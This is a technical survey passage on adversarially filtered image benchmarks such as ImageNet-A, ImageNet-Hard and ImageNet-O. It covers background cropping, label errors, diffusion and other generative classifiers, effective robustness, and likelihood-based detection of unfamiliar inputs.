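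One of the four sets tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model, compared with about 33% for guessing. Examples that were hard for the filter model were therefore hard for the other models too. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter model, and a model did much worse when it shared a pre-trained base with the filter model. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. ImageNet-A used a single design of filter model, and that choice could similarly distort its rankings.

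### What cropping reveals

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that backgrounds caused much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A. Its objects tend to be smaller than those in ImageNet, and their surroundings more cluttered or unusual. The researchers made heatmaps for 100 of the images. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the region that led to the wrong answer did not overlap the object.

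Ten volunteers then drew a box around the object in every photograph, and Li and colleagues cropped the photographs to the boxes. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object in the network's input, so they repeated the test with the object kept at roughly its original size, and accuracy was 16.94%. Removing the background therefore accounted for about 17 points of the gain, and enlarging the object for about 8.

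ResNet-50 started at zero because the images were selected for its errors, so changing the crop could only raise its accuracy. That may explain a little of its gain, but networks that were not filter models also improved. ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.85% to 34.80%, and the best network in the comparison, a version of EfficientNet-B7, rose from 44.73% to 59.63%.

The volunteers had an advantage over a classifier because they knew what to look for. To find the objects automatically, Li and colleagues trained an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and labels them. With ResNeXt-101 as its core, the detector scored 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the plain classifier at the same image size.

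Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *ImageNet-Hard*. They found that the objects in ImageNet-A tend to lie near the centre of the picture. Enlarging each photograph and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. It also raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a transformer that was not used to filter the dataset, from 9.64% to 24.69%. Some of the progress on ImageNet-A could therefore come from networks learning to zoom in on the centre.

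They also gave each network 324 versions of every photograph, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted the photograph as solved if the network labeled any version correctly. ResNet-50 solved 66.68% and CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, solved 98.45%. These are upper bounds, because only someone who knows the answer can pick the right crop. There are 200 classes, so guessing a different label each time would solve every photograph within 324 attempts. Using only the 36 most useful crops is more informative, because guessing would then solve 18% of the photographs, while ResNet-50 solved 55.68%.

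Zooming helps less when the correct answer isn't known in advance. Taesiri and colleagues adapted a method called MEMO, which adjusts a network to each test picture so that its predictions on several versions of the picture are confident and agree with each other. When the versions were random zooms, ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 0% to 1.31%, and a better-trained variant's rose from 7.97% to 13.61%.

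For networks trained only on ImageNet, much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A is in finding the object. Li and colleagues consider this a drawback for studying recognition, because many practical systems locate objects in a separate step. A model that has to answer a question about a whole photograph must find the object itself, so clutter is a fair test for it.

ResNet-50 still got three-quarters of the cropped images wrong, so background doesn't explain all of its errors either. Li and colleagues built a harder set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from the cropped images by removing those with tiny objects and those that ResNet-50 now recognised. Two trained volunteers scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of its images, while the best network scored 49.57% on the whole set. Both volunteers failed on the same 47 of the 600, so not every image that survives repeated filtering is easy for people.

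### Scores from CLIP to 2026

CLIP and its successors, which learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, have replaced networks trained only on ImageNet as the usual starting point. To classify a photograph, they compare it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and choose the closest match. They do not generate anything, but many vision-language models use one of them to process images.

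The first three rows of the table come from Taesiri and colleagues, and the rest come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of networks of this kind.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Perception Encoder, smallest version | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 85.6% |
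| CoCa | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 85.4% | 92.6% |

CLIP and ViT-B/32 do about equally well on ordinary ImageNet, yet CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A is more than seven times as high. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. The largest networks do better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet. This is possible because ordinary ImageNet requires a choice among 1,000 classes, many of them similar, while ImageNet-A has only 200, which are easy to tell apart.

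These comparisons are unequal in several ways. ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage because the test was built from images it misclassified. The largest version of Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures and works with images 448 pixels wide, twice the width CLIP ViT-L/14 uses. Li and colleagues also warn that training pictures from the internet may come from sources similar to those of ImageNet-A, which was collected from public websites. A high score could then reflect training on the same sources, or even on the same photographs.

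By 2020, before the 2021 paper appeared in its final form, a very large network trained with far more pictures than ImageNet contains had reached 83.7% accuracy, according to Li and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that ten times as much labelled data raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only about nine points, and they saw more promise in better architectures. Their comparison was accurate for ResNet-50, but they underestimated what much larger networks could do with much more data.

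Wrong labels limit how much higher scores can go. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had an annotator label a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing the official labels and estimated that about 10% of the official labels are wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). A model that always answered correctly would then score around 90%, though a model could score higher by matching some of the wrong labels. The 92.6% that *Perception Encoder* reported in April 2025 is already close to that, and slightly above the students' estimated accuracy.

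ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best models, and small differences among them mean little, but it can still separate weaker ones. The smallest and largest versions of Perception Encoder are seven points apart on ordinary ImageNet and 30 points apart on ImageNet-A.

### Stricter filters collect wrong labels

When a test set becomes too easy, researchers can filter again with a stronger model, as Taesiri and colleagues did to build ImageNet-Hard. They took images from seven existing collections, including ImageNet-A, and kept only those that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. They then removed doubtful cases, which left 10,980 images. CLIP scored 1.86% on these, as expected from the selection, and the best network in the original tests scored 39%.

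Selecting images that a model gets wrong keeps mislabelled images along with hard ones, because a model that gives the right answer still counts as wrong when the official label is mistaken. Guo measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. They found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. One ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. A set of 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those had wrong labels. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong therefore retained about a fifth of the mislabelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

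Many of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong. Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. Guo found that for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet itself, none of the accepted labels was correct. Correcting these labels changed the best model's accuracy on those images by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

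When Guo applied ImageNet-A's filtering rule to ImageNet's validation images, 24.1% of the images that passed had wrong labels, more than twice the share Guo estimated for ImageNet-A itself. The months spent selecting ImageNet-A's images by hand probably account for much of the difference, although the original photographs also came from different sources. Li and colleagues still found errors in ImageNet-A, including a photograph labeled "ambulance" with no ambulance in it and one labeled "cucumber" in which the slices were really eyeshades.

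### Object detectors

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied adversarial filtration to object detectors. The researchers took EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained to recognise 80 categories in MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and ran it on about 1.9 million photographs from OpenImages. They kept a photograph if the detector was more than 80% confident about an object missing from the existing annotations, or mislabelled an object that was in them. This rule favours confident mistakes, whereas the rule for ImageNet-A required only low confidence in the right answer.

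The filter left 43,860 photographs. Five annotators checked the objects in each one and rejected any that were mislabeled, blurred, partly hidden or only depicted, for instance on a billboard. The final set has 7,934 photographs, 18.1% of the candidates.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the objects, places the boxes accurately and chooses the right labels. EfficientDet-D7 fell from 53.4 on MSCOCO to 13.6 on the new set, a drop of 74.5%. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, fell from 21.2 to 13.5, a drop of 36.3%. Lau and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones.

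That conclusion is too strong for this pair, because EfficientDet-D7 was the filter model and some of its fall was inevitable. Detectors that were not used for filtering give better evidence. RetinaNet fell from 39.2 to 11.1 and Mask R-CNN from 37.9 to 15.2, so their advantage over Faster R-CNN on ordinary scenes largely disappeared. But many of the errors involve things outside the 80 categories, such as a shark that the detector labels "airplane". When Lau and colleagues stopped counting those errors, the smaller EfficientDet-D4 scored 29.6 and Faster R-CNN 22.8, so some progress on familiar categories did carry over.

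These hard images also seem to be rare in the training data, which nobody had established for ImageNet-A. For example, MSCOCO has no "fish" category, so it contains few underwater photographs. Lau and colleagues mapped the features of all three collections in two dimensions and found that the new set was concentrated where MSCOCO was sparse. Such maps can distort distances, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

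The detectors made a different kind of mistake from the classifiers. Their confidence hardly changed when the researchers replaced the background with a new scene, such as a forest or a road, and fell only modestly when the researchers swapped patches inside the box until the shape was barely recognisable. The detectors seem to rely on local texture and ignore the surroundings, even where those would help. For example, water around an object is a reason to doubt that it is an aeroplane.

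### Models hardened against computed changes

Newer networks show the same pattern as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues compared 22 models from seven families, including six hardened versions of CLIP. The hardened versions did about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but worse on ImageNet-A, where they scored 34.17%. SigLIP2 had the highest score on ImageNet-A.

The team also used two tests that do not come from ImageNet-A. The first consists of photographs of objects with misleading text attached, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog". Robust CLIP scored 31.6% on real photographs of this type, again lower than ordinary CLIP. The second consists of animal pictures that an image generator made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", which a search program had repeatedly altered to make a classifier fail. Ordinary CLIP scored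 38.25% on these pictures. They are not natural adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are synthetic and optimised against a model.

Jia and colleagues suggest that training against tiny pixel changes may even make a network more vulnerable to natural variation. The results support this for the versions they tested, but the reason is less clear. In heatmaps for cluttered ImageNet-A scenes, robust CLIP's attention was spread widely instead of concentrated on the object. Ordinary CLIP's heatmaps looked similar, so this cannot explain the gap between the two.

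They also switched off CLIP's attention heads one at a time. These are the components that decide which parts of a picture to combine. When images contained misleading text, certain heads reacted strongly to the lettering and contributed to the errors. No consistent group of heads stood out for ImageNet-A, so removing a few heads is unlikely to solve the problem.

SigLIP2 also held up comparatively well when the networks served as image encoders in question-answering systems. That comparison is less direct because SigLIP2 was paired with Gemma 2, a recent language model, and CLIP with an older question-answering design. The difference in results could come from the image encoder or from the rest of the system.

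## Comparing generative and ordinary classifiers on hard images

The classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A all learned to map a picture directly to a label, and they made many of the same mistakes. A generative classifier instead uses a model that can produce pictures of each category, and it picks the label under which that model gives the picture the highest probability. If the shared mistakes come from how ordinary classifiers learn, a generative classifier might avoid them. A 2023 test on ImageNet-A seemed to support this idea, but later comparisons have been mixed.

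### From likelihoods to labels

An ordinary classifier estimates p(label | picture), the probability of each label given the picture. A generative model that takes a label as input supplies the reverse, p(picture | label), which is the picture's likelihood under that label. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(label | picture) = p(label) × p(picture | label) ÷ (the sum of p(label) × p(picture | label) over all labels)

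The prior, p(label), is the probability of a label before seeing the picture, based on how common the category is. Researchers usually give every label the same prior, which then cancels out. Suppose a photograph's density is 6 under "red fox", 3 under "grey fox" and 1 under "coyote". With equal priors, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If grey foxes were ten times as common as each of the other animals, "grey fox" would get 30/37, or 81%. A uniform prior suits a test set with similar numbers of pictures in each category, but in ordinary use it would favour rare categories too much.

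### How a diffusion model classifies a picture

The lower bound on which a diffusion model trains measures, in practice, how well the network can predict noise that someone has added to a picture. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use that prediction error in place of the likelihood. Their diffusion classifier works as follows:

1. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and a random pattern of Gaussian noise, ε.
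2. Mix the picture x with the noise: x_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε, where a_t shrinks as the noise level rises.
3. For each label in turn, give the network the mixture and the label, and record the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise actually added.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and patterns, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

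The correct label helps because it describes the image under the noise. A network that has learned what a Great Pyrenees looks like can separate a photo of one from the noise more accurately when given the label "Great Pyrenees" than when given "Samoyed", another large white breed.

The classifier has to test every label on the same noise samples, because the error varies widely from one sample to the next, while the difference between two labels is small and fairly steady. Suppose the errors for the right and wrong labels are 100 and 101 with one noise sample, and 140 and 141 with another. If the classifier tested the right label only on the second sample and the wrong label only on the first, it would compare 140 with 101 and choose the wrong label. With the same sample for both labels, the right label's error is lower by 1 in both cases. Statisticians do the same when they weigh the same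 people before and after a diet instead of comparing two different groups.

Intermediate noise levels are the most informative, presumably because light noise hides too little of the picture for the label to matter and heavy noise leaves too little to recognise. But spreading the samples evenly over all levels worked best in the team's experiments.

The method is very slow. In the main ImageNet test, the team measured the error 250 times for each of the 1,000 classes, or 250,000 times per picture, whereas an ordinary classifier processes each picture once. With Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, classifying a single ImageNet picture took about 1,000 seconds, even though the program dropped unlikely classes early.

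### Effective robustness

A classifier with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs usually has higher accuracy on shifted ones too. To find out whether a new method adds anything beyond this, researchers need to compare its score on shifted photographs with the score its ordinary accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example with two imaginary classifiers. One falls from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on shifted ones, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on shifted photographs only because its ordinary accuracy was so much higher.

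The team evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data and fitted a line through the 78 models with no special training for robustness. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Researchers convert each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which spreads out values near 0% and 100% (*Interpreting CLIP*, 2023). Suppose the line for some test lies one logit below the line where ordinary and shifted accuracy are equal. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has a logit of 1.39, so its predicted logit on shifted data is 0.39, or 59.5% accuracy. If the model actually scores 65%, its effective robustness is 5.5 percentage points.

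For several shifts the line fits very closely, and most methods meant to make classifiers robust leave them on it. The main exception in 2020 was training on much more data, which did not always help. Effective robustness can mislead on its own, because a method can lift a model above the line while lowering both of its scores. Networks hardened against computed changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, but the hardened versions of ResNet-50 scored on average 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than the unhardened network.

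On ImageNet-A, models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while above that point scores climb steeply. A single line does not fit this pattern, so Taori and colleagues fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

The kink comes from how the test set was made. Ordinary classifiers tend to classify the same pictures correctly, so a network weaker than ResNet-50 mostly gets right what ResNet-50 also gets right, and the filter removed all of those pictures. The additional pictures that a stronger network gets right are mostly among those that remain. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 adds 3.5 points on ImageNet and less than one point on ImageNet-A. Moving from ResNet-101 to ViT-B/16, a transformer, also adds 3.5 points on ImageNet but 16 on ImageNet-A.

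This reasoning assumes that the images that are easy for ResNet-50 are also easy for a new model. A model that makes different mistakes would get some of the remaining images right, and so appear above the line, even if it were no better overall.

### The 2023 results

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues applied their method to DiT, a diffusion model that generates images of ImageNet's classes and was trained only on ImageNet. They compared it with networks trained on the same photographs. ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet contains images of objects in varied scenes.

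| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 4.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 64.4% | 32.1% | 11.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 39.9% | 20.8% |
| Diffusion classifier, 256 pixels | 77.5% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion classifier, 512 pixels | 79.1% | 66.7% | 33.9% | 30.2% |

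The diffusion classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 15 to 25 points above the fitted line. The team knew of no earlier method that had achieved significant effective robustness without extra training data. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was also notable, because DiT's only data augmentation was mirroring the photographs, whereas ordinary classifiers usually depend on much stronger augmentation.

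But the classifier showed no such gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The 256-pixel version did about as well on both as ViT-L/32, an ordinary transformer with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. It scored seven points lower than ResNet-101 on ObjectNet.

The method also turns text-to-image generators into classifiers by using a short description in place of each label. Stable Diffusion used this way correctly classified 61.4% of a sample of ImageNet, although only about 3% of ImageNet's test pictures would have passed the quality filters for its training data. Winoground is a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The diffusion classifier scored 38.5% on it, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), 89.5% for people and 25% for chance. Stable Diffusion uses the same OpenCLIP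 model to represent text, so its modest improvement over OpenCLIP must come from how it connects the words to the picture.

### Why the ImageNet-A result may overstate the advantage

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues themselves suggest an alternative explanation. A diffusion classifier's errors may be less correlated with those of ResNet-50, the model used to filter the images, than other networks' errors are.

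Their own figures support this in part. ViT-L/32 is an ordinary classifier, but its design differs greatly from ResNet-50's. It matches ResNet-101 on ImageNet and beats it by 7.2 points on ImageNet-A. The 256-pixel diffusion classifier beats ResNet-101 by 15.3 points, so switching to an ordinary transformer is enough to get nearly half of that gain. The lack of any gain on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet fits the explanation as well, since neither test was filtered with ResNet-50. (It would also fit if those tests simply involve a kind of shift that generative classifiers handle no better.)

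*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) provides further evidence from two much weaker generative classifiers. Both correctly classified only about half of a set of ordinary photographs from 100 classes, compared with 92% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A they scored 4.8% and 3.2%, while ResNet-50 scored 2.0%. A classifier that fails on half of all ordinary pictures is unlikely to be more robust than ResNet-50. More probably, it makes different errors from ResNet-50, which raises its score on this test. The team used only ten ImageNet-A pictures per class, so the 3.2% score could be above ResNet-50's by chance.

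A cleaner test would filter the original photographs again, once with a transformer and once with a diffusion classifier, and compare the rankings. If the diffusion classifier's lead disappeared with the transformer filter, the choice of filter would explain the lead.

Resolution also complicates the comparison. Going from 256 to 512 pixels raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet and by 10.2 points on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers also benefit from larger inputs. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that enlarging the input from 224 to 320 pixels raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 7.0% to 15.5% for a well-trained ResNet-50 and from 19.9% to 23.6% for DeiT-S, a small transformer. This agrees with the cropping experiments, in which enlarging the objects also helped.

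At 256 pixels, the diffusion classifier scored slightly below ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A. It has 15 points of effective robustness only because ViT-B/16 is more accurate on ordinary photographs, so the line predicts a higher ImageNet-A score for ViT-B/16. At 512 pixels, the diffusion classifier was clearly ahead, but none of the ordinary networks in the comparison had a 512-pixel version. It is therefore unknown how much of the 30.2% is due to the generative method.

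The result also depends on the scoring formula. When the team replaced squared error with absolute error, accuracy at 512 pixels fell from 79.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet and from 30.2% to 13.2% on ImageNet-A. The theory supports squared error, not absolute error, so this drop is no reason to dismiss the better score, but other researchers would need to use the same formula to test the claim.

### Modelling the whole input

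*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) offers an explanation for why generative classifiers might be more robust. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that usually appears with the right label but does not determine it, such as water behind a duck. A core feature is part of the object itself, such as the shape of the duck's bill.

An ordinary classifier can label most of its training pictures correctly and confidently from the shortcut. Those pictures then produce almost no error, so training on them no longer teaches the network anything about bills. The network then memorises the few pictures in which the shortcut fails. A generative model has to account for everything in the picture, the bill as well as the water. It can always raise the probability it gives a picture, so it keeps learning from every example. When it classifies, it can still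 weight some features more than others, depending on how reliably each goes with the label.

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested the idea on five standard datasets. They trained diffusion models for images and small language models for text. In the language models, a label token comes first, so the likelihood of the remaining tokens can be compared across labels. None of the methods used information about the shortcuts.

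| Collection | Test on shifted data | Standard training | Best of three other methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group of birds and backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group by hair colour and gender | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from another period, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
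| CivilComments | Worst group of online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier came first on all five datasets, though on CelebA it beat simple rebalancing of the training data by only half a point. On Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW it also had higher ordinary accuracy than standard training. On CivilComments it gained eight points on the worst group but lost nearly 11 points of ordinary accuracy, which fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

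The generative classifiers show effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, where they lie above the trend for ordinary classifiers, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results are noisy. On Waterbirds, where their gain is most striking, and on FMoW, they lie further along the same trend, so they are better classifiers in general but don't show effective robustness.

All models in the main comparison were trained from scratch. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the ordinary classifiers weaker than those used in practice, which usually build on a pre-trained network. In a preliminary check on CelebA, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch but still did not match the generative classifier's effective robustness. The check did not cover the other four datasets.

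On CivilComments, the ordinary classifier's learning signal from majority examples quickly fell almost to zero, while the generative classifier's stayed strong for both majority and minority examples, as the theory predicts. The team then trained one language-model design in three ways. It scored 35.7% on the worst group when it learned to predict only the label, 35.4% when it learned to predict the label and the text separately, and 61.4% when it learned to predict the text from the label. The improvement therefore depended on using the label to model the text, not just on modelling the text.

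Model size doesn't explain the results either. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets performed little or no better, and the generative model was smaller on CivilComments.

The diffusion models had an advantage because the network that compresses their input images had already been trained on other images. Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple statistical compression fitted to each dataset. Results improved on two of the three datasets, including Camelyon, where accuracy rose to 93.8%. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still almost twice the score of standard training, but a good part of the Waterbirds gain, the largest in the table, came from the pre-trained network.

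A generative classifier can be accurate without generating good images. On CelebA, the diffusion model reached about 90% accuracy although its sample pictures had obvious flaws. The classifier only compares how probable a picture is under each label, so it can classify a picture correctly even if the picture is improbable under the right label, as long as it is even less probable under the others.

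### When the advantage vanishes

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a case simple enough to analyse in full. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature:

- a core feature, drawn from a bell curve centred on the label, with standard deviation σ
- a shortcut of fixed size B, whose sign matches the label 90% of the time
- 1,024 noise features that have nothing to do with the label

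The ordinary classifier is logistic regression, which finds the boundary that separates the training examples by the widest margin. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and picks the class whose distribution makes the example more probable.

With σ at 0.15, the core feature alone identifies the label almost perfectly. The generative classifier and logistic regression were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but the generative classifier did much better on examples where the shortcut indicated the wrong label. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression kept relying on it until there were thousands.

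Raising σ to 0.6 reversed the result, and the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. The core feature alone would still have given the right label about 95% of the time, more often than the shortcut. But the generative method gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, and the core feature now varied a lot.

The results also depend on how much the noise features vary. When they vary little, logistic regression does better on both ordinary and shifted data. When they vary a lot, it overfits to them and the generative method does better on both. At intermediate levels, logistic regression does better on ordinary data and the generative method does better on shifted data, as on CelebA and CivilComments. Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that neither approach is better everywhere. They assigned the five collections to these regions after seeing the results,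 because nobody can yet measure B or σ for a set of photographs. No one can therefore use the analysis to choose a method in advance.

A generative classifier should help when a familiar object appears in a misleading setting, such as a cow on a beach. If the object itself is unusual, like a dog with five legs, its core features have changed, and the argument gives no reason to expect an advantage.

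### A generative classifier without diffusion

If the benefit comes from modelling the whole input, other kinds of generative model should share it. Chen and colleagues tested this with VAR, an autoregressive image model that represents a picture as tokens on increasingly fine grids and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. VAR computes a likelihood in one pass, without averaging over noise samples.

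Their classifier narrows the candidates to ten labels using only the coarser grids, then to three using the full likelihood. To choose among those three, it averages the likelihood over slightly altered copies of the image, because a change too small to see can alter 69% of the tokens. The researchers also trained the model further to make it more sensitive to the label.

All the models in this comparison were trained on ImageNet. The first column of results covers 100 of its classes, and both generative classifiers used 256-pixel images.

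| Classifier | ImageNet, 100 classes | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 2.0% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9% | 14.4% | 55.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 21.7% | 52.0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 16.2% | 53.7% |
| VAR classifier | 89.3% | 10.0% | 34.0% |

The VAR classifier nearly matched the diffusion classifier on ordinary images with 89 times less computation, though it still needed about 275 times as much as ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-A, it beat the ResNets but not the transformers, and it had no noticeable advantage on the other distribution-shift tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness other researchers reported for diffusion classifiers doesn't extend to VAR.

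The results on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, are the most useful for separating the explanations. ResNet-50 was not used to select those drawings, yet the diffusion classifier beat it by eight points despite lower accuracy on photographs. Uncorrelated errors cannot explain this, so diffusion classifiers seem to have some real robustness to this kind of change. The VAR classifier scored more than eleven points below ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues infer that the benefit probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective itself. That is plausible for images, but it doesn't explain the gain on CivilComments, where the model was an autoregressive language model that was not trained to remove noise.

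### Gradual changes in generated pictures

Diffusion classifiers did badly on *CNS-Bench*, a test that controls the strength of the shift. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of ImageNet classes and gradually changed each one, for example by adding snow or making it look more like a cartoon. They tested more than 40 classifiers on the full set, which has 192,168 pictures and 14 kinds of change. Filters removed pictures that no longer showed the intended object, and a user study estimated that about 1% of the remaining pictures still had this problem.

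The diffusion classifier was so slow that the team tested it on only about 12,000 pictures, with snow and cartoon style as the only changes. Even this took around 4,000 hours of GPU time, four times as much as running all the other classifiers on the benchmark. Its accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points for an ordinary transformer on the same pictures. The gap widened as the changes became stronger.

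This is weak evidence against the 2023 result. The test covered only two kinds of change, used synthetic pictures, and ran the diffusion classifier at 256 pixels. Dünkel and colleagues also scored the labels by absolute error, which they said performs best. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that absolute error helps Stable Diffusion on some tasks but roughly halves the ImageNet-A accuracy of DiT, the model used in this test. Repeating the test with squared error might narrow or close the gap.

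A transformer that first learned to fill in hidden patches of photographs and then trained as an ordinary classifier had the smallest drop on those pictures, 5 points. Learning to reconstruct pictures may therefore make a classifier more robust without the extra computation of comparing likelihoods for every label. Li, Kumar and Pathak found no such benefit when they added text prediction to an ordinary classifier of online comments, but their model learned both tasks at once from a single dataset.

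## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's likelihood

When an input is unlike anything in a model's training data, refusing it or passing it to a person is often safer than acting on the model's output. An out-of-distribution detector gives every input a score and flags inputs whose scores pass a threshold. For example, *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot hand that plans its movements with a diffusion model. The controller samples several plans from the current position and averages their likelihoods. If the average is too low, the hand starts a recovery movement.

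Likelihood is an attractive score for detecting unfamiliar inputs because a generative model can compute it without labels. But a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to its training data, and each proposed correction fails in some cases.

### ImageNet-O

The simplest score is an ordinary classifier's confidence, with lower confidence indicating a less familiar input. ImageNet-O tests this score on images that make it fail. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the much larger ImageNet-22K and removed everything that belonged to ImageNet-1K. They kept the images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. Earlier researchers had used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs, some of which could be detected from simple pixel statistics. ImageNet-O is harder because its images differ from ImageNet's only in subject. For instance,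 it has pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not among ImageNet's classes, although triceratops is.

The test mixes the 2,000 anomalies with 10,000 ordinary validation images, 50 from each of 200 classes, and sorts all 12,000 by score. The detector flags every image above a threshold in this list. Precision is the share of flagged images that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. Moving the threshold down the list traces a curve of precision against recall, and the detector's result is the area under this curve (AUPR). A perfect detector puts all the anomalies first and scores 100%. A random order scores 16.67%, because about one in six flagged images is an anomaly wherever the threshold lies.

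ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than ranking the images at random. This is partly because the images were selected from those that a network of the same design had labelled confidently. But other networks did little better. ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and the transformer DeiT-base scored highest, at 24.8%. Three other detection methods did not substantially improve the results.

AUPR depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. With 2,000 ordinary images instead of 10,000, a random ranking would score 50%. Most research on likelihood uses a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the proportion.

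Some of ImageNet-O's images are not out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found objects from ImageNet-1K in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O sample. In three other sets the share was above 50%. Sometimes a known class appears under another name, as with "pickle" and "cucumber", and sometimes a known object is in the background. Selecting images that a classifier labelled confidently, as ImageNet-O did, probably made this worse, because a picture that contains a known object is especially likely to get a confident label.

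Tests of anomaly detection penalise better models when an image labelled as an anomaly contains an object from an ImageNet class. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a transformer recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, so its confidence was high and the test counted a missed anomaly. ResNet-50 recognised nothing in the picture, and the test counted its low confidence as a success.

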